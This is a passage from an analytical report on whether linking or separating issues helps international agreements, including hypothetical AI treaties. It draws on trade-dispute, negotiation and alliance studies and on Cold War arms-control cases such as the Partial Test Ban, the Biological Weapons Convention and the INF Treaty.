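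*Does Limited Punishment Limit the Scope for Cross-Retaliation?* (Chisik and Onder, 2017) models a related problem in the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules limit retaliation to the size of the original breach and direct it to the same sector unless that would be impractical or ineffective. In the model, retaliation of a given size hurts the violator less when it falls on an unrelated sector, so allowing cross-sector retaliation encourages larger violations. But after a breach both governments prefer this milder penalty, so they do better to rule it out in advance.

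By 2017 the WTO had made exceptions in three cases, authorising Antigua and Barbuda, Ecuador and Brazil to retaliate across agreements by suspending obligations such as intellectual property protection in disputes with the United States or the European Community. All three were weaker economies in disputes with a much larger one. A country with no frontier AI developers would be in a similar position if a major power broke a limit on training, since it could not retaliate by training a larger model of its own.

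### False alarms

All of this assumes that governments can tell who has cheated, which in AI they often could not. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the prompts in an evaluation can significantly change the results, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Two governments could therefore test the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it broke a treaty.

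Suppose four agreements each carry an independent 5 per cent chance per year of a false alarm, and that an alarm permanently ends cooperation. An alarm ends only the agreement it concerns if penalties are separate, but all four if they are linked. The chance of at least one alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent. Each separate agreement therefore has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years, compared with 13 per cent for the linked set. The difference would be smaller if alarms tended to occur together, for instance because a diplomatic crisis made each side suspicious about everything.

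False alarms also weaken deterrence, since a government has less to lose by cheating on an agreement that may collapse anyway. If issues A and B each have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the linked agreement has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a year of full compliance. The multiplier falls from 4 to about 2.6, which reduces the future loss from cheating from 20 to 13. The gain from cheating is 16, so the linked agreement fails. A separate agreement on B would still hold, since the loss from cheating (9.5) exceeds the gain (6). In this example, a false-alarm rate of about 2.4 per cent on each issue would undo the benefit of linking.

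Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives a similar warning about firms. If each of two markets has a one in four chance of a slump that looks like cheating, linking them raises the chance of a price war in both from 1/16 to 7/16. He also considers a more forgiving rule, under which firms punish severely only when both markets look bad. A similar rule for the four AI agreements, requiring two alarms in the same year, would reduce the yearly risk of total collapse from 18.5 to about 1.4 per cent. But a state could then cheat on one agreement and blame bad luck. Thomas finds that the rule does not help when alarms are rare, because a cheater can count on there being no second alarm.

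Chisik and Onder cite work by Josh Ederington showing that linking can do harm when countries mistakenly believe they have seen cheating, and can help when they fail to detect real cheating. A larger penalty makes up for a smaller chance of being caught. This suggests reserving linked penalties for breaches that are hard to find but unmistakable once found, such as an undeclared data centre, and not applying them to a disputed test score.

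Experience with arms control suggests that governments are unlikely to settle such disputes by themselves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United States and Russia accuse each other of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia also alleged American non-compliance when it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals.

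### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the best-known environmental treaty with a trade penalty, covers a narrow subject. Governments adopted it in September 1987 to cut the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It took effect in January 1989 and now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. It bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch to substitutes.

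Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, explain how the Montreal Protocol's trade ban could produce nearly universal membership. Suppose staying out saves a country 30 but costs it 1 for each member that refuses to trade with it. The country stays out if the treaty has 20 members and joins if it has 40. Above the tipping point of 30, each new member increases the remaining outsiders' incentive to join. Below it, the treaty may never grow. The Protocol therefore came into force only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

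It is harder to establish how much the trade threat mattered. In *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (2016), the economist Ulrich Wagner used the dates on which countries ratified the Protocol to estimate how they influenced one another. Barrett and Dannenberg read his results as showing that the trade restriction made early ratifications lead to others. The rival explanation is that countries joined because of the money on offer. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the other parties had agreed to the fund. Substitutes for CFCs were also becoming available then. The trade ban probably did bring countries in, but its effect is difficult to separate from those of the fund and the substitutes. Wagner's evidence is also about why countries joined, not why they complied.

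The Protocol's members also faced little retaliation. William Nordhaus has proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on outsiders. Barrett and Dannenberg criticise the proposal for assuming that outsiders would promise not to respond with tariffs of their own. They do not consider such a promise credible. If retaliation is possible, linking either fails or works only when enough countries expect the others to join. This is a serious difficulty for any plan to use trade to put pressure on China.

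An AI treaty could copy the Protocol most easily if it dealt with chips. A small number of companies made CFCs, and customs officers could check shipments. Scholefield and colleagues cite a similar argument that governments can detect computing power, measure it and deny it to others because it depends on physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. Evaluation results do not have any of these advantages.

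### Exit clauses

Most treaties allow a government to leave lawfully, which limits what any penalty for breach can achieve. Finke compared past treaties to design exit terms for a hypothetical treaty capping training compute, signed by China and the members of NATO. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms required six months' notice and the Biological Weapons Convention required three. Both also required the departing government to claim that "extraordinary events" justified leaving. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice but no reason.

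For AI, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and the signatories would need time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

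The fixed term makes self-enforcement harder. In the last year, neither government has any future cooperation to lose, so both have reason to cheat. Because each can foresee this, it also has little reason to comply the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. A good chance of renewal would prevent this. Finke's worry is more practical: developers who expect the treaty to lapse would spend its final years preparing to speed up.

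Bundling makes the wording of withdrawal clauses more important. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government that uses such a clause must leave the whole treaty unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. This discourages governments from leaving over minor complaints, but a government that withdrew over a serious objection to the training cap would also have to abandon incident notification and the nuclear-command pledge. Separate exit clauses for each part would avoid this, but China might then buy its chips and withdraw from the testing disclosure it had given in return. Governments therefore need a common exit clause for promises they have traded for each other and separate clauses for promises worth having by themselves.

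## Negotiation experiments and statistical studies of treaties

Theory shows which trades are available to negotiators, but not whether they will find them. Psychologists have studied this in laboratory negotiations, where the experimenter decides whether people discuss the issues together or one at a time. Political scientists have compared hundreds of real negotiations, in which governments choose the procedure themselves.

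### Logrolling in the laboratory

Logrolling is a trade in which each side gives way on what matters less to it, as in the earlier example of testing disclosure and chips. In a typical experiment, each negotiator has a private table of points. Suppose two people are negotiating over how soon to report AI incidents and how much access to give inspectors. The first can earn up to 40 points on reporting and 10 on access, and the second can earn the reverse. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 25 points. If each concedes the issue worth only 10, each gets 40.

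If neither side may accept fewer than 30 points, meeting halfway produces an impasse. The better deal is hard to reach when negotiators must settle one issue before opening the next, because whoever concedes first must rely on the other's goodwill to get anything in return.

In *Compromise and Logroll* (1970), Froman and Cohen found that trading across issues was more efficient than compromising on each one. Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman similarly found in *Negotiation in Small Groups* (1989) that groups that discussed the issues as a package did better than groups that discussed them one at a time.

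Weingart, Bennett and Brett (1993), in *The Impact of Consideration of Issues and Motivational Orientation On Group Negotiation*, also examined how often groups failed to agree. In their first experiment, 84 participants negotiated in groups of four. Some groups considered several issues simultaneously and others considered them one by one. The experiment also compared cooperative negotiators with individualistic ones, who were concerned with their own results. Simultaneous discussion improved the quality of the deals and made agreement more likely, and a cooperative attitude also improved quality. But there were only 21 groups, or about five for each combination of agenda and attitude, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

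In a second experiment, groups that discussed the issues simultaneously exchanged more information and understood each other's priorities better. In the example above, the negotiators cannot make the trade until they learn that one cares mainly about reporting and the other about access, and discussing both issues together gives them more chances to find out.

Weingart and colleagues found that cooperative groups could overcome the limits of a sequential agenda through reciprocity, with one member's concession leading to another's. An issue-by-issue agenda is therefore less of a disadvantage when the parties expect each other to return favours. The United States and China have less reason to expect this of each other than cooperative volunteers do, so the laboratory evidence for packages is more relevant to them. But they also have less reason to reveal their priorities, and a package offers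 little advantage without that information.

The decision rule also affects the outcome. In *Group negotiation* (1988), groups that needed unanimity were more likely to combine their interests and achieve higher joint results than groups that decided by majority. Groups with both a majority rule and an explicit agenda divided the resources more unequally. Treaty negotiations resemble the groups that needed unanimity, since a state can refuse to sign. When an international body decides by majority vote, the majority has less reason to offer the minority anything.

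### When there are many issues

More issues allow more trades, but they also make the best trades harder to find. Suppose two negotiators could earn 80 points between them from two issues and earn 72. With six issues, they could earn 200 and earn 150. Their total gain is larger, but their share of the possible gain has fallen from 90 to 75 per cent. In *On Solving Puzzles with Numerous Pieces*, a thesis on complex negotiations, Warsitzka (2020) examined both the total and the share in experiments, and used the share in a meta-analysis of earlier studies.

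Warsitzka also ran five experiments on mental accounting, the habit of sorting gains and losses into mental categories. Negotiators who sort issues by topic look for trades within each topic and can miss better ones between topics, a problem the thesis calls the "topical-accounting disadvantage". Governments make this sorting part of their organisation when they divide the issues among ministries.

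These experiments can show cause and effect because the experimenter sets the agenda. But the negotiators, who are usually students, bargain for only minutes or hours, over issues that someone has already defined and assigned values to, and no legislature can reject the result. The experimenter also gives each side whatever the deal provides, so nobody can take the other side's concession and then withhold their own. The results are therefore evidence about whether people reach agreement and how much value they find, but not about whether they keep their promises.

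### Trade offers in alliance negotiations

To measure the effect of linkage between governments, researchers need records of failed talks, because signed treaties alone cannot show how often governments tried linkage without success. Archives preserve treaties much better than records of failed talks. For a 2012 study of European military alliances, Poast searched published diplomatic histories, including those of A. J. P. Taylor and Paul Schroeder, for alliances that governments had discussed but never concluded, and added these to a database of signed alliances.

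Poast reported in a later article, *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (2013), that the full collection covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 181 ended in agreement. He looked for offers of trade cooperation because governments can, and often do, negotiate trade and alliances separately. Britain's 1946 defence pact with Jordan combined the two by promising that neither country would treat the other's commerce worse than that of its most favoured partner. Poast doubted that shipping, fishing and seabed drilling could be separated in the same way in the Law of the Sea talks. His results therefore concern external linkage, between separable issues, and provide little evidence about internal linkage, between issues that depend on each other, such as model evaluation and training limits.

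Poast used matching, which pairs each negotiation that had a trade offer with a similar one that did not and compares how often the two groups reached agreement. He judged similarity by features such as the number of states, the size of the smallest army, and whether the states were neighbours, were in a crisis or had negotiated together before. In his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, he estimated that such offers raised the rate of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945.

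That figure depends on the assumption that no offer was made when the histories mention none. Historians may well have left out offers that came to nothing, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. Poast therefore calculated an upper bound of 23 points for the effect, allowing for unrecorded offers in some failed talks.

For 1815 to 1859, he found that a trade offer instead reduced the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. He had expected no benefit in this period, because European governments did not generally regard trade agreements as valuable until Britain and France signed one in 1860. If he is right, adding an issue helps only when the other side wants what is offered, as theory also predicts. He advises great caution, however, because the sample is small.

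The later result, a 36-point estimate, also rests on fewer than a dozen cases, because the 308 negotiations include only 12 recorded trade offers and at least one was made before 1860. Some of the "offers" were closer to demands. In 1816 Spain asked Britain for help against rebellions in its colonies, but Britain would agree only if Spain opened those colonies to British trade, and Spain refused. An American offer to sell chips and an American demand that China buy soybeans would both link trade to security, but they would affect the talks very differently.

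### The selection problem

Matching cannot remove every difference between talks that governments chose to link and those they kept separate. Suppose governments hold 100 easy negotiations, of which 80 per cent succeed, and 100 hard ones, of which 40 per cent succeed, and that trade offers have no effect on either rate. If governments make trade offers in 30 of the easy talks and 10 of the hard ones, 70 per cent of the talks with an offer succeed, compared with 57.5 per cent of the rest, so linkage appears to raise the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. If they instead make offers in 10 of the easy talks and 30 of the hard ones, the rates are 50 and 62.5 per cent, and linkage appears to lower the success rate by 12.5 points.

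Studies could plausibly overstate or understate the benefit of linkage. Poast cites George Downs and colleagues for the view that states add issues to a treaty only when they were likely to agree on the main one anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit. But governments that fear looking weak may hold back an offer until the talks are in trouble, which would hide some of the benefit.

Poast's later work suggests that his matching may have missed whether the participants had compatible war plans. In *Arguing About Alliances* (2019), he argued that alliance talks succeed mainly when these plans are compatible, and that when they conflict, an attractive alternative to the alliance makes failure more likely. Governments with compatible plans might also be more willing to offer each other trade. If so, compatible war plans would explain some of the success that Poast had attributed to trade offers.

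The political scientist Tongfi Kim, reviewing the book in Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-7* (2021), thought its theory could include side payments, especially when war plans conflict but the parties lack good alternatives. Kim also warned that a government desperate for an alliance may propose a plan close to the one its partner wants, and that an outside observer would then mistake desperation for shared interests. Negotiators on AI risk could make the same mistake by treating a rival's agreement to a safety agenda as proof that it shares their goals.

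Missing records remain a problem in recent diplomacy. Poast describes how American officials told Slovenia to take a prisoner from Guantánamo Bay if it wanted a meeting with President Obama. The exchange never happened, and the offer became known only because diplomatic cables became public. Konken and Lee set out to list every attempt by the United States and Canada to negotiate a trade or investment treaty between 1975 and 2020, using press releases, archived government websites and leaked cables. They expected trade agreements, which cover many issues and sometimes several countries, to fail more often than investment treaties, which follow rigid templates. This was a hypothesis rather than a result, but it conflicts with the idea that adding issues generally makes agreement easier.

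### Farm trade

Negotiations over farm trade provide a better measure of how much governments concede. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, studied 267 cases from 1970 to 1999 in which the United States pressed Japan or the European Union to lower barriers to agricultural imports. Each case was one product in one negotiation, so beef appears ten times. Davis included talks that achieved nothing, and classed each outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation.

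Davis scored linkage from 0 to 3. Talks about agriculture alone scored 0, and talks that loosely combined several sectors scored 1. The Tokyo Round of 1973 to 1979 scored 2, because it covered many sectors but ended in ten agreements from which countries could choose. The Uruguay Round scored 3, because countries had to accept the results as a whole. She then estimated how changing one feature of the talks would affect the chance of major liberalisation, with everything else held at its average.

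| Change in the negotiation | Effect in Japan (percentage points) | Effect in the EU (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong link to other sectors instead of none | +70 | +41 |
| Ruling that the policy broke trade rules | +66 | No significant effect |
| Settlement in formal consultations before a ruling | No significant effect | +24 |
| Strongest threat instead of none | +38 | No significant effect |

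Linkage has the largest effect for both. Davis argues that this is because a package gives exporters a reason to lobby against farmers. When the head of the world trade body proposed a single text for the Uruguay Round in December 1991, Japan's export association endorsed it at once and urged the government to be more flexible on agriculture. Japan eventually ended its ban on rice imports. At the 1998 meeting of a Pacific trade forum, where countries could choose which parts to accept, Japanese business stayed largely silent and the government refused to make even a small concession on fish. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004), the published article, reached the same conclusion, and its case studies also showed that linkage changed which groups mobilised.

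The results for Japan also show that a narrow negotiation can work when a legal body can rule on the dispute. A ruling by a trade panel raised the chance of major liberalisation from about 28 to 93 per cent, almost as much as a strong link did. Bilateral talks over American beef in the early 1980s only expanded Japan's import quota, whereas a legal dispute ended the quota in 1988. The Uruguay Round then brought a further partial reduction in the tariff. Rulings had less effect in Europe, which kept its ban on hormone-treated beef despite losing twice. No body comparable to a trade panel can rule that a government has broken its AI commitments, so negotiators who separate AI issues lack the rulings that made narrow trade disputes effective in Japan.

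Threats worked less reliably than linked negotiations. In Japan, their effect depended on how many lower-house seats the governing Liberal Democratic Party held. When the United States made a specific threat, Japan had a 15 per cent chance of making a major concession if the party held 40 per cent of the seats, and a 74 per cent chance if it held 60 per cent. Davis did not find this pattern for linked negotiations. A leader with a weak majority may be able to defend a painful concession made as part of an exchange, but not one made under foreign pressure.

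The estimates are less certain than they look, because nearly all the strongly linked cases come from the Uruguay Round, which supplied about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones. The round lasted more than seven years and involved over a hundred countries, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of linking issues from the effects of the round's other unusual features. Products in the same round were also not independent tests, since a breakthrough on one could affect the others. Davis's margin of error for Japan, 11 points either way, is therefore probably too narrow.

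Her measure of success also has limits. She counted replacing an import quota with a tariff as major liberalisation, although a new tariff can be high enough to keep out most imports. And she measured what governments agreed to do without checking whether they did it.

### Whether governments keep linked agreements

Direct evidence on compliance is scarcer. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, studied alliances with buffer states, such as Poland between the world wars, which lie between two rivals that are fighting or have recently fought. Other governments are reluctant to defend buffer states because these states are so exposed to invasion. Poast therefore considered them a hard test for any method of strengthening a promise.

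He found that buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies than buffer states in other alliances. They also suffered fewer attacks by third parties and avoided invasion and occupation more often. Only the first result measures compliance directly. The other two could reflect either outsiders' belief that the alliance would hold or other reasons they had to stay away.

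Poast overgeneralized in concluding that if linkage works for buffer states, it should improve compliance in nearly any context. A government that values a buffer state highly has reason both to trade with it and to defend it, so the trade provisions may reflect commitment rather than cause it. Allies also cooperate against someone else, whereas parties to a limit on AI training would be rivals restraining themselves. Other governments can see when an ally fails to send troops, but a secret training run might go unnoticed for months.

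Evidence about human rights may be closer to the case of AI, since both concern what governments allow inside their own borders. Poast cites a 2005 study by Emilie Hafner-Burton, who found that governments respected human rights more when a trade agreement explicitly made its benefits depend on their doing so. The reward was market access, which the other side could withdraw.

Selection also biases figures on compliance. Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues found that allies broke their obligations only about a quarter of the time. In Poast's data, 41 per cent of negotiations failed, which led him to suggest that allies looked reliable partly because governments chose their partners carefully and signed only what they expected to honour. If bundling brings reluctant governments into an AI treaty, they may comply less often than governments that would have joined without it, even if the bundle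 makes each reluctant government more likely to comply than it would otherwise have been.

The experiments and statistical studies agree most closely on whether linkage helps parties reach a deal, and both suggest that it does when each side values what the other offers. Their agreement is informative because the methods have different weaknesses. The experiments lack real stakes, and the statistical studies cannot control who links issues. Davis's farm data are the main evidence on linkage's effect on how much an agreement requires. Laboratory scores don't measure this, because two negotiators can both score well with a deal that trades chips for a weak safety promise. The experiments provide no evidence on compliance, and the alliance evidence suggests, but does not establish, that linkage improves it.

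### AI clauses in trade agreements

Governments already put some rules that affect AI into larger packages. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, examined 16 trade agreements involving 50 countries. They looked for clauses in five areas, most of which are about data and not about AI systems themselves:

- Data privacy: how organisations may collect, process and transfer personal information.
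- Cross-border data flows: whether companies may move data from one country to another.
- Location of computing: whether a government may require companies to keep their data and computers on its territory.
- Open government data: whether companies and the public can use information held by the state.
- Domestic data infrastructure: cooperation on such things as digital identity and systems that can exchange data.

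None of these areas covers model evaluation, incident notification or limits on frontier development. The clauses on data flows and the location of computing are often binding, but they mainly restrict what governments may do to companies. They could also complicate safety policy. For example, a government that wanted to inspect the computers used for training might first seek to require companies to keep them within its borders, and it would have to check whether its trade agreements allowed that.

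Khorana and Mahate scored each agreement from 1 to 5 on three features in each area: how much space it gives the subject, how central the clauses are to the text, and how strongly they bind. A clause that says governments "shall" do something scores higher on the last feature than one that says they "may" or that only encourages them. Because the three scores have equal weight, two agreements can get the same total even if they differ in how strongly they bind, which is the difference that matters most for AI risk. For example, a full chapter in the main text that only encourages action could score 5, 5 and 1, while a firm duty in a less prominent place could score 3, 3 and 5, giving each a total of 11.

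One study found that countries' agreements are converging faster in the subjects they cover than in how strongly they bind. A small group of "rule-makers" writes standard clauses, and most other countries accept them. This is consistent with smaller countries agreeing to AI rules to get market access, but it doesn't prove that they did so. The sample includes only agreements with such clauses, so it cannot show whether adding them made a trade deal easier or harder to conclude.

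The pattern of strong and weak clauses fits Davis's account of farm trade. Companies that sell digital services across borders gain directly from free movement of data and have reason to lobby for binding rules. No comparable group of exporters backs open government data, and the clauses on it are weak. A safety clause added to a trade agreement would probably be weak too, unless some industry would lose market access if governments omitted or ignored it.

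## Arms control agreements reached by separating issues

Declassified records help explain why the United States and the Soviet Union removed issues from the talks that led to several Cold War treaties, and what became of those issues afterwards. This is hard to learn from statistics on hundreds of negotiations. These Cold War talks all ended in agreement, so they cannot show how often separating issues fails.

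### The Partial Test Ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. The idea began as a small part of larger packages. In May 1955 the Soviet Union included a test ban in a disarmament plan that would also have closed every foreign military base, a condition the United States could not accept because of its commitments in Europe. President Eisenhower endorsed a ban in 1957, but only if both sides also stopped making material for nuclear weapons and admitted international inspectors. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, judge that the two governments made their proposals of the early 1950s mainly for propaganda. A package suits a government that wants to look peaceful without reaching a deal, because the government can include a condition that the other side is sure to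 refuse.

From 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over nuclear testing alone, but got stuck on underground tests because instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The United States also wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev regarded the inspectors as spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country's position was.

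The two sides bargained over the number of inspections each year:

| Date | American and British demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Twenty inspections would have covered about a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. Part of the later gap between the two sides' numbers came from a misunderstanding. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, wrote that Khrushchev seemed to think an American ambassador had offered to settle for two to four inspections, but the ambassador reported mentioning only eight to ten. Khrushchev may have believed that his offer of two or three already met the American demand.

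President Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five. If five was his minimum and three was Khrushchev's maximum, there was no zone of possible agreement on a comprehensive ban. The two leaders also disagreed about procedure. In a joint letter to Khrushchev, included in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote that Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and the details later, but that they could not agree on a number until they knew how the inspections would work.

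Leaving underground tests out of the ban made inspectors unnecessary, because each side could detect other kinds of tests from outside the other's territory. The United States had suggested this in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev accepted the idea on 2 July 1963, in a speech in East Berlin, but linked it ambiguously to a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, according to the U.S. State Department's *Events Leading up to the Harriman Moscow Mission*.

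Western negotiators then tried to remove the pact from the talks as well. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, reported that Macmillan agreed to seek a test ban "untied to other issues" (Harriman 1963, *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*). When Harriman met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections but did not press for the pact, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Two days later the American team still feared that the Soviets would delay the test ban to get the pact, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. The Soviets did not delay it, and the negotiators finished the text on 25 July.

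The United States had proposed the same partial ban before without success, so leaving out underground tests cannot by itself explain the agreement. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had alarmed both governments. Harriman thought that Khrushchev, who was quarrelling with China, mainly wanted to isolate it as the one country refusing to join a popular treaty. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would put pressure on China's nuclear programme. Both leaders probably wanted a partial ban more in 1963 than when the United States first proposed it.

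The treaty achieved its main purpose of reducing radioactive fallout. The three signatories stopped testing above ground, although France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. But the signatories tested more weapons than before. The annual figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 591 American, Soviet and British tests by the end of 1963 and 1,199 afterwards. The average rose from about 31 tests a year through 1963 to about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, when the United States carried out its last test.

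This increase resulted partly from concessions Kennedy made to get the treaty ratified. To win the support of the American military chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, he promised them extensive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The treaty postponed the question of underground tests, and Kennedy's promises strengthened the programme that a later ban would have to stop.

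Governments negotiated a comprehensive ban on nuclear testing only in 1994 to 1996. It still has not entered into force, although 179 countries have ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Several of the countries whose ratification it requires have not given it, and Russia withdrew its own in 2023. The largest nuclear powers have observed a voluntary moratorium since the 1990s, but that is now in doubt. In late 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and his officials failed to clarify whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025).

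### Biological weapons without chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but let countries make and keep them. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty against biological warfare, in a working paper that CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* dates to 6 August. The Soviet Union and its allies responded in 1969 with a draft covering both kinds of weapon, and many non-aligned countries also preferred a single treaty.

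Soviet diplomats argued that scientists and earlier agreements had always treated chemical and biological weapons together, that both harm only living things, and that armies would deliver them in similar ways. James Leonard, the American delegate in Geneva, replied that the two were intrinsically different. According to the records of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, he rejected the argument that, because both were weapons of mass destruction, negotiators had to deal with them at the same time. In Haas's terms, the Soviet Union presented the link as substantive, and the United States denied that it was.

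Biological weapons were easier to give up than chemical weapons because an epidemic could spread back to the army that started it, and the United States had already decided to destroy its biological stocks. A treaty that covered only biological weapons therefore required little of the United States beyond what it had already chosen to do. Pearson notes in *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions* that both superpowers still had chemical weapons in the early 1980s.

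On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty on biological weapons and toxins alone. Guhin, in *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, a White House memo of the same day, called this a substantial move towards the American position. Guhin thought the Soviets were assuming, among other things, that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol, since their ambassador had earlier hinted that ratification would allow them to change their position. If so, the Soviet decision to separate biological from chemical weapons was informally linked to another treaty. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

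The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A member that suspects cheating can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In November 1971, a British MP had already asked the government to restore a provision for the UN Secretary-General to automatically investigate any complaint that a country had used such weapons (Hansard, 1971).

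The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a very large biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Yeltsin banned the work in 1992. The newspaper *Izvestiya* concluded in its headline that the work had been going on and "we were deceived", according to the translation listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*.

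Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had also promised, in Article IX, to pursue a ban on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the biological treaty. It created an organisation with its own inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed.

Biological weapons might have come under inspection if they had stayed in the same negotiations as chemical weapons, but only if the whole package had survived two decades of talks in which the superpowers were unwilling to give up their chemical arsenals. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for, because a small laboratory can make them with equipment that has ordinary medical uses. Later talks on adding inspections to the biological weapons treaty collapsed in 2001. Separating the issues brought a ban on biological weapons sooner,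 but it also encouraged governments to accept weak enforcement because they assumed, wrongly in the Soviet Union's case, that nobody would much want the weapons.

### From Reykjavik to the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gives the closest comparison between tying and separating issues, because the same two leaders tried both within 14 months. The Soviet Union had aimed SS-20 missiles at Western Europe, and the United States had deployed Pershing II missiles there in late 1983. The Pershings could reach Soviet territory in minutes, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called them "a gun pressed to our temple". Each government therefore had good reason to want the other's missiles removed.

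When Gorbachev met President Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he offered to eliminate these missiles in Europe as part of a larger package. The two countries would also halve their strategic weapons, which could reach each other's homelands, and promise to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 for ten years. In return he wanted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) contains both sides' transcripts. Reagan saw SDI as insurance against a future madman with nuclear missiles, while Gorbachev feared that it would allow a first strike. The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told the Americans that their plan to cut missiles while continuing SDI would need "an exceptional level of trust".

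The summit ended without any deal, even on intermediate missiles, where the two sides had come close. Reagan complained in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the Soviets had taken a major step backward by insisting on a single package aimed at killing SDI.

In early February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow and told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, that talks could progress only if each issue was negotiated separately. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to "untie the package". The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, show that in April Gorbachev agreed to include shorter-range missiles and offered more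 thorough inspections than the United States was ready for, and that in July he agreed to destroy the missiles in Asia as well. He and Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846.

### Other explanations for the INF Treaty

Soviet economic strain, which many people give as the reason for the treaty, can't easily explain why Gorbachev refused a separate missile treaty at Reykjavik in October and proposed one in February. He already believed at Reykjavik that the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. That belief can explain why he wanted arms control in general.

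A declining fear of SDI fits the dates better. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, argue that by early 1987 Gorbachev and his circle no longer saw SDI as a likely first-strike weapon, partly because Soviet physicists doubted that it would work. However, his scientists had told him before Reykjavik that extra warheads and decoys could defeat it cheaply, yet he had still insisted on the package. In the Politburo notes of 26 February 1987 (National Security Archive, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*), he still says that the Soviet Union needs its SS-20s to delay SDI. His fear had probably weakened enough to make the concession tolerable, but it had not disappeared.

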